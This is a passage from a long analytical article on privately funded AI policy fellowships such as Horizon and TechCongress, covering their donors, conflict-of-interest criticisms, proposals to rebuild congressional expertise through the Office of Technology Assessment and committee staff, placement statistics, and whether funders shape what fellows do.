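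The critics also have financial backers. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blogger's commentary, pointed out that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial ties with a conservative institute overseen by Trump's former chief of staff. The New York Post article promoting the report quoted the head of Build American AI without mentioning who funds that group. Its parent is Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group. These ties don't make the report's figures wrong, but it is odd for an article to complain about hidden money while leaving out its own source's donors.

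The attacks intensified in September 2026. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that senior figures in the administration were targeting effective altruism, and *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The same week, *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) relayed accusations of a coordinated campaign to shape AI policy. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that critics told Fortune the administration was trying to distract people from growing public concern about AI. Whether or not the attacks are fair, they matter to the fellowships because an agency head who thinks Horizon belongs to the enemy is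 unlikely to take its fellows.

Companies that want influence in Washington also have more direct ways to buy it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, about 15 times the largest known annual gift to Horizon. Still, campaign money can help a senator win an election, while a fellow works in the senator's office afterward and drafts memos.

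### Horizon's money and Moskovitz's Anthropic shares

Little public information is available about Horizon's funding. Open Philanthropy gave the initial $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million in 2023. That would pay about 112 people the $105,000 that most Horizon fellows earned that year. Horizon had far fewer fellows, so the money probably covered several years or other programs too.

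The Silicon Valley Community Foundation has given Horizon millions more. It manages donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors give money, take the tax deduction and later recommend which charities should receive the money. The foundation's name appears on the grant, and the donor can stay anonymous. The public can't tell whether any of this money comes from people with no connection to Moskovitz, or from people with large holdings in AI companies.

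Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its donors, like its fellows, "span the ideological spectrum". It also says it doesn't accept corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs. Refusing company money is a safeguard that would rule out an arrangement like the one at AAAS, but it doesn't rule out gifts from people who own or run AI companies. Those gifts could soon matter a lot more. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to the Bull Moose Project, and *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of money for AI safety depends on AI companies' stock market listings. If some of the founders' money reached Horizon, it would technically be an individual donation, but a senator deciding whether to host a fellow might reasonably see it as Anthropic's.

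Moskovitz has tried to reduce his own conflict of interest. In 2023 he promised that any profit from his Anthropic shares would go to his philanthropic work. In 2025 he transferred the shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner. He therefore can't profit from those shares if Congress passes a law that favors Anthropic, but the charity could while it holds them, and it would then have more to give away. The transfer removes most of the concern about personal gain, but it doesn't address objections to how he spends his philanthropic money.

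### Commercial gain, ideology and secrecy

Critics often run together three complaints that need different evidence and have different remedies.

The commercial complaint is that a funder will make money from policies its fellows help to write. A critic has to show that the funder has a financial stake and that a particular policy would make that stake more valuable. The AAAS program comes closest to meeting this test, because its donors were companies that Congress was considering regulating. Stretton made the same complaint about Horizon when he said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", but it fits Horizon much less well, because Horizon's main known donor was an investor in one AI company and has since given up the shares. A ban on corporate money and limits on what fellows can work on would address most of this complaint.

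**The ideological complaint** fits Horizon better. Moskovitz and Tuna have spent heavily for years to get policymakers to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously, and they very likely hope that funding AI fellows will help. Donors to think tanks routinely try to influence policy in the same way, and that isn't corrupt. It is harder to say whether this is acceptable in a government office, where the public expects staff to work on the priorities of the people it elected.

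The people who make this complaint want opposite things from government. Raji and Venkatasubramanian wanted more attention to bias and other present harms. Cruz objected to Schmidt's money partly because it supported an office working on one of those harms, "algorithmic discrimination". Venkatasubramanian had co-written the White House's 2022 blueprint on the subject. Sacks mostly wants less regulation. No choice of fellows could satisfy all of them, so some of the anger at the funders is disagreement about AI policy. The complaint still has some merit, because most people with views on AI policy can't afford to pay for government staff.

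The secrecy complaint has the strongest evidence. Horizon's website names fellows and their host offices, which is how reporters found many of them. But Horizon and Open Philanthropy wouldn't give basic figures in 2023, donors can stay anonymous by giving through donor-advised funds, and agencies don't publish a list of people on IPA assignments. Programs could fix much of this by publishing the name of every large donor and the amount given. That would meet most of Skaggs's demands, but it would do little about Raji's complaint that groups worried about present harms were badly outmatched in money and organization. Those groups would need rich donors of their own, or Congress would have to pay for its own experts.

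## The case for permanent public staff instead

Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, broadly welcomes privately funded fellowships, especially if they persuade technically skilled people to stay in government. But he asked Transformer why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". People who share his view say the fellowships don't fix the underlying problem, which is that Congress got rid of many of its own experts in the 1990s and never paid to replace them.

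Kosar thinks this problem is much older than AI. Members of Congress come from all sorts of backgrounds, and few know much about technology. In a parliamentary system, civil servants who work for the executive develop more of the policy. But Congress writes its own laws, so it needs experts who answer to it and not to the president. Kosar wants these experts partly so they can tell members what lobbyists have left out.

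### Committee staff

Anna Lenhart, who came to Congress as a TechCongress fellow and later advised Representative Lori Trahan on technology, thinks committees need the money most. She wrote this in November 2026, just after Democrats won the House. Hakeem Jeffries, who will probably become Speaker in January, had promised that Congress would again check the executive branch, but Lenhart pointed out that his list of goals included no plan to rebuild congressional staff.

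A 1946 law first let each standing committee hire experts in its subject, regardless of their politics. A 1970 law reserved some of these jobs for the minority party. Committee experts still do most of the long investigations and detailed drafting. In 2022, they drafted the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a broad privacy bill that never became law. Lenhart says that when committees have too few experts, an investigation shrinks to a letter, a press release and a hearing staged for social media, and lobbyists write parts of bills.

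| Year | House committee staff | House majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 2,233 | Democratic |
| 1994 | 1,947 | Democratic |
| 1995 | 1,258 | Republican |
| 2010 | 1,508 | Democratic |
| 2018 | 1,269 | Republican |
| 2022 | 1,178 | Democratic |
| 2023 | 1,170 | Republican |

Lenhart blames Newt Gingrich's 1995 cut, which accounts for about two-thirds of the jobs lost since 1992. But committees had already lost 286 people under Democrats. Democrats have controlled the House for two four-year periods since 1995. They added some staff in the first but ended the second with fewer than they inherited. That record is a reason to doubt that Jeffries will act without pressure, so Lenhart has good reason to press him now.

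### The Office of Technology Assessment

Max Moran of the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinizes the executive branch, wants Congress to rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it closed in the same purge. In September 2026, Moran argued that the OTA had given lawmakers a good source of information besides the industry itself, on subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of lie detectors. Tudor (2026) also suggested reviving the office, in *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*.

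Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. A study usually began with a request from a committee chair, though OTA's board or director could also start one. The board had six senators and six House members, split equally between the parties. For most of its last decade, OTA could employ up to 143 people, and they relied heavily on contractors and outside advisers. Their reports explained a technology's likely effects without recommending a policy. OTA produced about 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

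Critics said the Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA) reports were too slow to keep up with legislation, that some were biased, and that the office mostly served a small group in Congress. Their main argument in 1995 was that it duplicated other agencies' work. M. Granger Morgan, a former OTA staffer, wrote that year that a small office had simply got lost in the rush to shrink government. He later said in an interview for *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) that its prominent work on President Reagan's missile defense program had also got it into trouble.

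Senator Chuck Grassley, who had served on OTA's board since 1987, was one of its defenders. He warned in 1995 that without an unbiased source, Congress would have to rely on "organizations with a stake in keeping alive programs that benefit their interests". Almost three decades later, he investigated Eric Schmidt's fellows.

Congress defunded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) but never repealed the law that created it, so Congress could reopen the office by appropriating money and appointing a new board. OTA cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's dollars. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million.

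OTA's supporters in Congress have asked for far less. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final law did not include the money. Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) asked for the same amount. Six million dollars is about half of what Good Ventures gave Horizon in 2023, and 6% of Graves's estimate.

In late October 2026, Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced another bill to revive the office, this time with a Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte. It would require the office to answer questions within two weeks, a sensible response to the old complaint about speed. But Will (2026) reported in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that the bill specifies no funding, and Congress had only about two months left to pass it. The staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research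 groups for up to a year, so a revived office could have the same turnover as a fellowship and some of the same conflicts of interest.

Even a well-funded OTA wouldn't do a fellow's job. Suppose a committee will vote next week on a requirement to test AI models before release. An OTA report could explain what the tests can detect, but someone in each member's office would still have to read it, compare it with the bill and recommend a vote. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Dumb on Tech—and How It Can Get Smart* calls OTA "only a tool" and staffing the real problem.

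### The partial successor at the Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up a science and technology team in 2019, at Congress's direction. The team started with 49 people and now has more than 100, though GAO originally planned for 140. By September 2025 it had published close to 40 technology assessments, compared with the 16 GAO produced between 2002 and 2019. It also advises congressional staff and publishes short explainers, including a two-page one on AI agents.

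GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, says the team can meet "almost any congressional S&T need". Kosar calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA. GAO is mainly an auditor, and the team has no equivalent of OTA's bipartisan board. A 2019 review by the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening the existing agencies and creating a separate advisory office. By April 2024, Congress had strengthened the agencies but had not created the office, according to Takano (2024).

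Being on the public payroll hasn't made the team secure. In 2025 a House spending bill would have cut GAO's budget by about half, and GAO's head warned that he would have to reduce its science and technology work and recall most of the staff it lends to committees. But a newer bill would give GAO nearly 6% more than in fiscal 2026 (Heller, 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). GAO also plans to hire AI experts over the next few years (Will, 2026, *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*).

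### Temporary jobs on public money

A government can also pay for short-term experts itself. In June 2024, the General Services Administration announced 11 Presidential Innovation Fellows, who went to eight departments and agencies as senior advisers, according to Government Executive. The Energy Department wanted its fellow to help build AI tools to speed up permits for clean energy projects. It is unclear whether the program has taken another class since.

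This approach removes the private funder, but the expert still leaves after a year. The same applies to the larger US Tech Force, whose engineers serve for two years.

The closest example in Congress is Representative Nathaniel Moran's new AI fellow, who will work for him in the term that begins in January 2027. Moran wants someone with a background in AI, policy research or national security. The bill he has introduced to require AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches should give the fellow plenty of work. Irwin expects other members to create similar jobs.

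Nobody has publicly confirmed who will pay this fellow. The money probably comes from Moran's office budget, because his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, calls the job a "paid position" in his Washington office, and Irwin describes it as a personal staff job for which he is recruiting directly. But congressional offices also use "fellow" for people on outside salaries.

Britain has also changed its pay rules. Its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, is exempt from the usual civil service pay limits so that it can compete for top researchers. The government's science and technology department also encourages people in industry to take year-long secondments to the public sector. They usually remain employed by their company, so secondments are only a limited alternative to outside pay. In the US, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act doesn't allow companies to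 lend staff to agencies in this way.

### Why Congress has not paid

Congress sets its own staff budget, and even $100 million is tiny compared with total federal spending, so the main obstacle is political. Kosar says voters often assume Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more. Good Authority, a political science site, adds that members routinely campaign against "Washington", which includes the people who work for them. A member who votes for more staff risks an attack ad and gets little credit at home for a better-drafted bill.

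Lobbyists and interest groups also supply free information, which makes the shortage easier to tolerate even though the information is often one-sided. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, argues that relying on such sources makes it harder for the parties to agree on basic facts.

Party leaders may have reasons to keep committees weak. Lenhart says Gingrich's cuts moved power from the committees to the Speaker's office, and later Speakers of both parties have had little incentive to give it back.

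### Whether experienced technologists would take public jobs

Low pay is a serious problem for Congress. A junior aide earning $70,000 could make double that in the private sector, according to Slow Boring's *Congress needs to invest in itself*, and mid-career staff have even better offers. An aide with ten years' experience building AI systems would give up much more pay.

The TechCongress fellowship already recruits mid-career technologists for about $100,000 a year, and Congress could probably hire some of the same people for permanent posts at that salary. Others would refuse, because one year at reduced pay is much easier to afford than ten. Kosar doesn't expect public offices to attract people at the cutting edge of AI. He thinks people who know considerably more than the average legislator would be enough, and he is probably right when the work is reading bills and questioning lobbyists.

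Jobs testing the most capable models are harder to fill with permanent staff. Agencies would need an exemption like Britain's to hire the senior people in Horizon's Rapid Response program permanently at their current pay. OTA's old law may already allow such pay in Congress, because it lets the director set staff pay under policies the board approves.

More candidates than usual may be available this winter. Many technologists who left agencies in 2025 know how government works and have already accepted government pay. Newhouse (2026), in *Former federal employees urged to apply for thousands of congressional staff jobs*, reported that lawmakers see former agency employees as useful for overseeing the executive branch.

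Public jobs don't guarantee permanent expertise, though. In a 2013 survey that Good Authority cites, 63% of the Washington staff closest to policymaking were looking for another job within the next year, compared with 37% of American workers. The survey is old, and not everyone who looks for a job leaves. But if a congressional expert stays for only two years, the office gains little more than it would from a fellow who takes a second term.

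### Whether donor-paid fellows reduce the pressure to fund staff

A senator who can get an AI expert for free has less reason to fight for the money to hire one. This could matter even though there are few fellows, because fellows tend to go to the offices most interested in technology. Senators Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds both hosted several, and colleagues would be most likely to follow members like them in demanding a bigger staff budget.

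Fellowships could also increase the pressure for permanent posts by showing offices what an expert can do and by producing advocates like Lenhart. Graves has promoted a new OTA for years while the foundation he runs trains congressional staff in AI policy. The head of the Federation of American Scientists, which placed the fellows Schmidt supported, endorsed the October bill. Senator Ron Wyden has said he prefers to hire his own experts, which suggests that hosting fellows doesn't always satisfy an office. Statements like these are easy to make, though, and haven't produced a budget.

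The staffing figures don't show whether fellowships reduce permanent public staff. House committee staff grew by 18% between 1977 and 1992, when AAAS fellows were already working in Congress, so public staff can grow alongside experts paid from outside. The 1995 collapse came two decades before TechCongress existed. Committee staff fell another 10% between 2016, when the first TechCongress fellows started, and 2023, but GAO's technology team more than doubled after 2019. A few dozen fellows a year are unlikely to have caused either change.

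A better test would compare offices that hosted an AI fellow with similar offices that didn't, and count how many in each group later paid for an AI post. Nobody seems to have done this. Some TechCongress fellows moved into congressional jobs, which shows that some fellowships lead to public salaries, but not whether the host offices would have hired an expert sooner if they hadn't been able to get one for free.

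## What the placement records show

Nearly everyone these programs select finds a host office, and most former Horizon and TechCongress fellows go on to work in policy or government. The programs' own figures are good enough to support both claims. But nobody seems to have measured how many of these people would have ended up in policy without a fellowship, so a donor can't tell from the figures how much difference the money made.

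### How many people the programs have placed

Horizon had put more than 80 fellows in full-time placements by January 2026 and was training and placing another 35, its largest class yet, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job notice *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). The count starts in 2022, so it probably includes the 15 people in the class that Open Philanthropy ran, and it covers biotechnology as well as AI. If all 35 new fellows started work, Horizon has now placed about 115 people.

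In the same notice, Horizon also says the fellowship has helped more than 100 experts fill policy roles, a larger number that probably includes the same people plus the 2026 class, added early. It separately counts more than 60 participants in its Career Accelerator and over 1,000 people it helped through events, advising and headhunting. Those two groups don't belong in the fellowship's total because they can include people who never had a placement.

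Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* reports that TechCongress has placed nearly 140 people since 2015, including 15 in January 2026. InfluenceWatch's *TechCongress Foundation* gives a total of 75 in 2023, so almost half of the placements are from the past three years. TechCongress's totals differ slightly. Its *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections* gives 123, and its December 2025 announcement gives 130. Adding the 15 people from January gives either 138 or 145.

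Many of the fellows are not AI experts. Khan, who manages outreach for TechCongress, says the program first looked for people with science or engineering backgrounds, but later took journalists, geneticists, public health researchers and economists.

The AAAS program is far larger than either. It began with seven fellows in 1973 and had 281 in its 2024–25 class, about twice as many as TechCongress has placed in total. AAAS's *Program History* gives three different figures for the size of the alumni network: "nearly 4,000", "4,000+" and 4,645. Few of these people worked on AI, so the AAAS record is mostly evidence about fellowships in general.

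### Matching rates

In January 2026, Horizon said that 100% of its selected fellows find a host office. In the call for its 2027 class, which Binghamton University reposted, the figure was "nearly 100%". Horizon was due to match its 2026 fellows between those two dates, so perhaps one or two of them didn't find a host. One unmatched fellow out of 115 would explain the change.

TechCongress doesn't seem to publish a placement rate, but its 2026 class allows a rough estimate. TechCongress posted biographies of 16 fellows, one with no host office listed. Its *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows in the class, all with placements. It is unclear whether the sixteenth person failed to find an office, found one later or left for another reason. If that person never found an office, the rate was 94%.

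Given these rates, an engineer thinking of leaving a good job can be fairly confident that a place in either program will lead to a post. The rates are weaker evidence that host offices badly need the fellows, because the offices pay nothing and the programs have already vetted the candidates. Horizon can also keep its rate high by rejecting applicants who would be hard to place, including some who might have been very useful to the right office.

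### Where fellows go afterward

More than 90% of Horizon's alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government, according to the 2027 call. Founders Pledge earlier reported 100% retention, when Horizon had placed just over 50 people and not all of them had finished. About 80 people had been placed by January 2026, and some were still in their placements, so the newer figure probably covers several dozen alumni. In a group that small, three or four people leaving for industry would lower the rate by several percentage points.

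"Policy" is also a broad category. It presumably includes a fellow who spends a year at a think tank and then takes a permanent job there, without ever having worked in government. Horizon's examples of alumni employers are all public bodies: the State Department, the Department of War and a national commission on biotechnology. Horizon doesn't say in the call how many of the 90% work in government, or how long after the fellowship it checked.

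TechCongress uses a much narrower measure, the share of its fellows who have become full-time congressional staff. In December 2025 it reported 35 of 130, or 27%. The 35 seems to be a running total, since TechCongress added that year's five hires to the previous 30 without subtracting anyone who had left. Only two of the five new hires list AI by name among their subjects. The others cover areas such as export controls, defense technology and consumer protection.

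TechCongress also says that over two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector. The two figures are compatible, because a fellow can leave Congress for a federal agency or a state government.

About half of each AAAS class stays in policy, according to AAAS's *Alumni Career & Peer Support Resources*. A quarter return to their previous field, and the last quarter try something new.

| Program | People placed | Result after the fellowship | What counts |
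|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | More than 80 by January 2026, plus a class of 35 | Over 90% | Full-time roles in policy and government |
| TechCongress | 123 to 130 by the end of 2025 | 27% | Full-time jobs in Congress |
| TechCongress | Same fellows, date unclear | Over two-thirds | Staying in the public sector |
| AAAS | About 4,000 to 4,645 | About half | Staying in "the policy arena" |

Horizon's retention rate in this table is almost twice that of AAAS, but the difference may partly reflect whom each program selects. AAAS recruits mostly people with doctorates, many of whom can return to research, while Horizon looks for people who want a career in public service. A program that takes only committed people will have a higher retention rate even if it changes nobody's plans.

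A lower rate isn't necessarily a failure either. Khan says TechCongress wants to let people find out whether policy suits them, and some will sensibly decide that it doesn't.

### Surveys and evaluations

*TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr 2018), based on interviews with fellows and supervisors, still seems to be the only public outside evaluation of TechCongress. Half of the fellows were only about three months into their placements, so they had no later career to report. The evaluation had no comparison group, and Shorr put his suggestions about TechCongress's operations in a separate, confidential report.

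TechCongress told Shorr that the clearest success was an office keeping its fellow as permanent staff. That had happened twice by then, in the offices of Senators Ron Wyden and Brian Schatz. The number has since risen to 35, which is progress by the program's own standard, although the program also now takes many more fellows.

Founders Pledge asked more directly whether Horizon had changed people's careers. It interviewed several current and former fellows and other people who work in US policy. All the fellows said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to stay. This is encouraging, but only a handful of fellows were interviewed, and they had good reason to be grateful to Horizon. Founders Pledge recommended the program to donors but thought it was too early to judge its effect on careers with confidence.

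The most detailed figures from host offices cover AAAS fellows at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which hosted 133 of them between 2018 and 2022. USAID's *2018-2022 Final Monitoring, Evaluation, and Performance Report*, written by the contractor that employed the fellows, includes an optional survey of host offices. One office replied in the first year, 14 in the second and 28 in the third. The contractor lists 26 site visits to fellows in the second year and 38 in the third, so offices probably replied for about half of the fellows in the second year and about three-quarters in the third.

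The offices rated their fellows highly. On a five-point scale, agreement that the fellow had made a meaningful difference to the office's work averaged 4.93 in the second year and 4.79 in the third. Offices agreed just as strongly that fellows had done valuable work that nobody would otherwise have completed. The lowest scores, 4.29 and 4.46, were for the usefulness of the fellow's specific field of knowledge. General research and analytical skills scored higher, at 4.79 in both years, which is weak evidence against the idea that offices mainly need specialists.

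Scores this high can't distinguish an excellent fellow from a merely pleasant one, and satisfied offices may have been more likely to reply. But the agency paid for these fellows itself, so the praise is slightly stronger evidence than praise for free help would be.

AAAS's *Committed. Devoted. Connected* also reports that 88% of responding alumni gained lasting professional connections, 84% translate scientific material to help solve complex problems, and 76% continued to advocate for a specific policy. AAAS gives no date, response rate or number of respondents. The percentages aren't a retention rate, because someone can do all three things while working as a university professor.

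Evidence on programs like these is usually weak. Akerlof, Schenk and colleagues compiled a database of 174 programs for *Training researchers to engage in policy in the United States* (2025) and noted that little data existed on what such programs achieve. They also surveyed and interviewed the leaders of 12 programs in Virginia, who felt they had limited ability to use evidence-based methods in their work.

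### How experienced the fellows were

Public biographies are a poor guide to how many fellows had long careers. At least three of the 16 people on TechCongress's 2026 list had ten or more years of experience. Two give the number of years in their biographies, and the third has worked on national security technology since the September 11 attacks. The other 13 biographies list employers, projects and degrees but not how long anyone worked, so the true number could be much higher.

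Horizon's new senior levels have no track record yet, and its published rates combine everyone from junior fellows upward. TechCongress has placed mid-career people for years, but its totals don't separate them from early-career fellows.

Results may differ for senior people. A director at a technology company with 15 years' experience probably has better offers to go back to than a new PhD does, so fewer may stay. But that director would also have been less likely to enter government without help, so each one who stays is stronger evidence that the fellowship worked. Staying is weaker evidence for the Rapid Response program, because it encourages former government employees to apply. Someone who leaves the Commerce Department in 2025, returns as a fellow and then stays will count as a success, but may have been looking for a way back anyway.

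### Why high rates do not show an effect

The same problem already exists among mid-career fellows. According to their biographies, ten of the 16 people in TechCongress's 2026 class had worked in or for government before, counting military service and consulting for agencies. One had worked on Capitol Hill, another had advised a New York state senator on privacy and AI bills, and a third had assessed cybersecurity for the Government Accountability Office. If all ten are in the public sector in 2028, TechCongress can fairly say that they stayed, but it would be hard to argue that the fellowship brought them in.

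Even the fellows with no government experience were unusual before they started. They had heard about a fairly obscure program, written a policy memo for it and been willing to move to Washington, often for less money. The programs picked the most promising applicants. Some of the fellows would have found another way into AI policy, perhaps through a different fellowship or an ordinary job application.

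The effect of the fellowship is the share of fellows now in policy minus the share who would have entered policy anyway. The programs publish the share now in policy, but the share who would have entered anyway is unknown. Asking fellows doesn't help much, because most people can't reliably say what they would have done without the fellowship.

### What an extra person in policy might cost

A hypothetical example shows how much the missing number matters. Suppose Horizon places 35 mid-career fellows for one year on its 2027 terms. The salary, benefits stipend, professional development money and full moving allowance come to $153,000 per fellow, or about $5.36 million for the class.

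Suppose also that 90% of the fellows stay in policy and that 60% would have entered it anyway. The program has then added 30% of 35 people, or 10.5, at a cost of about $510,000 each. Changing only the share who would have entered anyway gives very different results:

| Would have entered policy anyway | People added | Cost per person added |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21 | $255,000 |
| 60% | 10.5 | $510,000 |
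| 80% | 3.5 | $1,530,000 |

The retention rate is 90% in every row, so a donor who knows only that rate can't tell whether the program costs $250,000 or $1.5 million per additional person. The program adds no one if 90% would have entered AI policy without it.

The example leaves out the cost of running the program. Each extra $1 million spent on recruitment, selection and training would add about $95,000 per person in the middle row. These costs aren't trivial. Horizon said in its January notice that a staff shortage was the biggest obstacle to growth, and the job it was advertising paid $90,000 to $110,000 or more.

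This estimate also leaves out the value of the work fellows do during the placement, which may be the main benefit. If each fellow's year in a Senate office is worth $100,000 to the public, the net cost of the class falls to about $1.86 million, or $177,000 per person added in the middle row. If that year is worth more than $153,000, the program's benefits exceed its cost even if every fellow goes straight back to industry. Nobody has a good way to put a dollar value on work such as improving the questions asked at a hearing, so donors have to guess.

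Other omissions make the results harder to interpret. Someone who would have entered policy three years later anyway counts as no gain, although the public got three extra years of work. Someone who stays for 18 months counts as much as someone who stays for 20 years. A fellow may also take a think-tank job that another capable applicant would have had, in which case the field gains very little.

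### A study that could measure the effect

The best evidence would probably come from comparing applicants whom Horizon or TechCongress barely accepted with those they nearly accepted. Suppose Horizon ranks its finalists and has room for 35. The people ranked 30th and 40th are likely to be similar in ability and ambition, but only the first gets a fellowship. If fellows just above the cutoff are much more likely to work in policy five years later than people just below it, the fellowship is probably the reason.

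The programs would have to record each finalist's rank before making offers and keep those records. Researchers could then look up every finalist's job after one, three and five years. Public staff lists and professional profiles would be better sources than a survey, since rejected finalists have little reason to respond. The researchers should also count government jobs separately from think-tank jobs, and define those categories before seeing any results.

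One class would be too small for this comparison. If each side of the line had 15 people, with 90% of one group and 60% of the other working in policy, the 30-percentage-point gap would have a margin of error of about 29 points either way. Combining five classes would reduce the margin to about 13 points, enough to tell a large effect from none.

Some people just below the cutoff would get into another fellowship. The study would then measure what Horizon adds to the existing alternatives, which is what a donor to Horizon should want to know, but it would underestimate the value of having such fellowships at all. The results would also apply mainly to borderline candidates. The top-ranked fellow might have had a policy career anyway, or might have been the hardest person to lure away from an AI company.

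A weaker option is to match each fellow with someone of similar age, education and work history who never applied. That would be easier to arrange, but people who apply to a policy fellowship are more interested in policy than people who don't, and researchers can't measure that difference from résumés.

Measuring the effect on host offices would need a different experiment, and a similar one has been done in Congress. Akerlof and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania State University project that connected researchers with randomly chosen congressional offices. Those offices used more research in legislation than the offices that weren't chosen, and said they valued research more. Placing a full-time fellow is a much bigger intervention. Fellows also choose among offices and would object to a random posting, but TechCongress could randomly decide which of the interested offices get to interview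 fellows first.

Researchers don't have to wait five years to study fellows' careers, because Horizon's earliest fellows started in 2022 and TechCongress's in 2016. If either program kept its old applicant rankings, a researcher could look up where the people who narrowly missed selection work today.

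## Whether funders shape what fellows do

Funders could shape what fellows do through direction, which means telling fellows what to work for once they are in the job, or through selection, which means choosing which people, subjects or host offices get a fellow, without giving any instructions. For example, a donor who wants AI companies to need a license could direct a fellow in a senator's office by asking for a paragraph in a bill. Paying only for people who already favor licensing, and never speaking to any of them, would be selection. There is no public evidence of a funder directing a fellow, but there is good evidence that Open Philanthropy's program chose its first fellows partly because they shared the funder's interests.

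### Who gives fellows their instructions

In the call for its 2027 class, which Binghamton University reposted, Horizon promises that the host office will supervise and direct all of a fellow's work. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the fellow and the host choose the subject together. His examples included technology infrastructure in Africa and auditing AI tools for equity. Neither is closely related to the catastrophic risks that most concern Open Philanthropy.

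Several host offices gave similar accounts to Politico for *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior aides. The House Science Committee said its fellow worked under policy staff on the committee's own priorities, including American competitiveness. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had mostly worked on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories and research. These accounts are plausible because a fellow who wants a permanent job on Capitol Hill has to please the legislative director rather than the donor, though offices would be unlikely to admit to letting an outsider run their staff.

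The original program still gave Open Philanthropy some leverage. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the call for the 2023 class, allowed a second term "by mutual agreement between Open Philanthropy, the fellow, and a host organization". A fellow who wanted another year therefore had a reason not to annoy the funder, even if nobody at Open Philanthropy ever asked for anything. Horizon also offers a possible second term, but doesn't say in its 2027 call who has to agree to it.

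For the 2022 class, Open Philanthropy made grants to some of the host organizations as well as to the fellows. One fellow went to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy. The center says it has complete discretion over its research. Even so, supervision by the host is a weaker safeguard when the fellow's funder also pays the supervisor. This problem doesn't arise in a senator's office, which runs on public money.

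### What fellows did on AI policy

Open Philanthropy listed drafting legislation among a congressional fellow's duties, along with educating members and building coalitions. If a fellow helped write an AI bill, that would show only that the program was working as described. To show that the funder directed the fellow's work, a critic would need further evidence, such as a message in which the funder asked for a change.

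Photographs from inside a Senate forum on AI in September 2023, which was closed to the public and the press, show at least two Horizon fellows, one from Heinrich's office and one from Senator Mike Rounds's. The photographs don't show what anyone said. Both senators were leading the Senate's work on AI, so their AI aides would probably have been there whoever was paying them. Deborah Raji, one of the program's main critics, also attended.

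The fellow who went from OpenAI to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office is a more serious case, because Blumenthal was planning a licensing system that OpenAI's chief executive had publicly supported. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether the fellow was helping with the plan, only that the senator makes "his own, independent decisions on policy". The fellow's last job is a good reason to ask about loyalty to a former employer, but it isn't evidence that Open Philanthropy, a separate organization, gave any instructions. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who worked on the plan with Blumenthal, also supported licensing.

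Of the two fellows who worked on limits on chip exports, one did ordinary committee work at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other, a data scientist at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, studied whether the controls could reduce "converged AI and bio risks", according to a Horizon profile that the Washington Examiner quoted. The second fellow's topic is more revealing because it combines the two subjects Open Philanthropy set up the fellowship to cover. The bureau may have asked for this research. But if the fellow proposed it, it would be a good example of how selection works, because someone chosen for an interest in AI and biological risks would have found a way to study them in government.

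In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Senators later added it to their version of the annual defense bill. Before drafting the act, while hosting a Horizon fellow, Banks's office wrote letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about Nvidia's relationship with China. The timing makes it reasonable to ask whether the fellow was involved. The newspaper asked Banks's office, which didn't answer. Even if the fellow wrote every line, they could have been following Banks's instructions.

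The lack of evidence that fellows take direction is only mildly reassuring, because little of what happens inside a congressional office becomes public, and the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress. The Act does apply to federal agencies, so a reporter who suspected that a fellow at the Commerce Department was taking direction could request the fellow's emails with Horizon, but nobody seems to have published any that contain instructions.

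### How Open Philanthropy chose its first fellows

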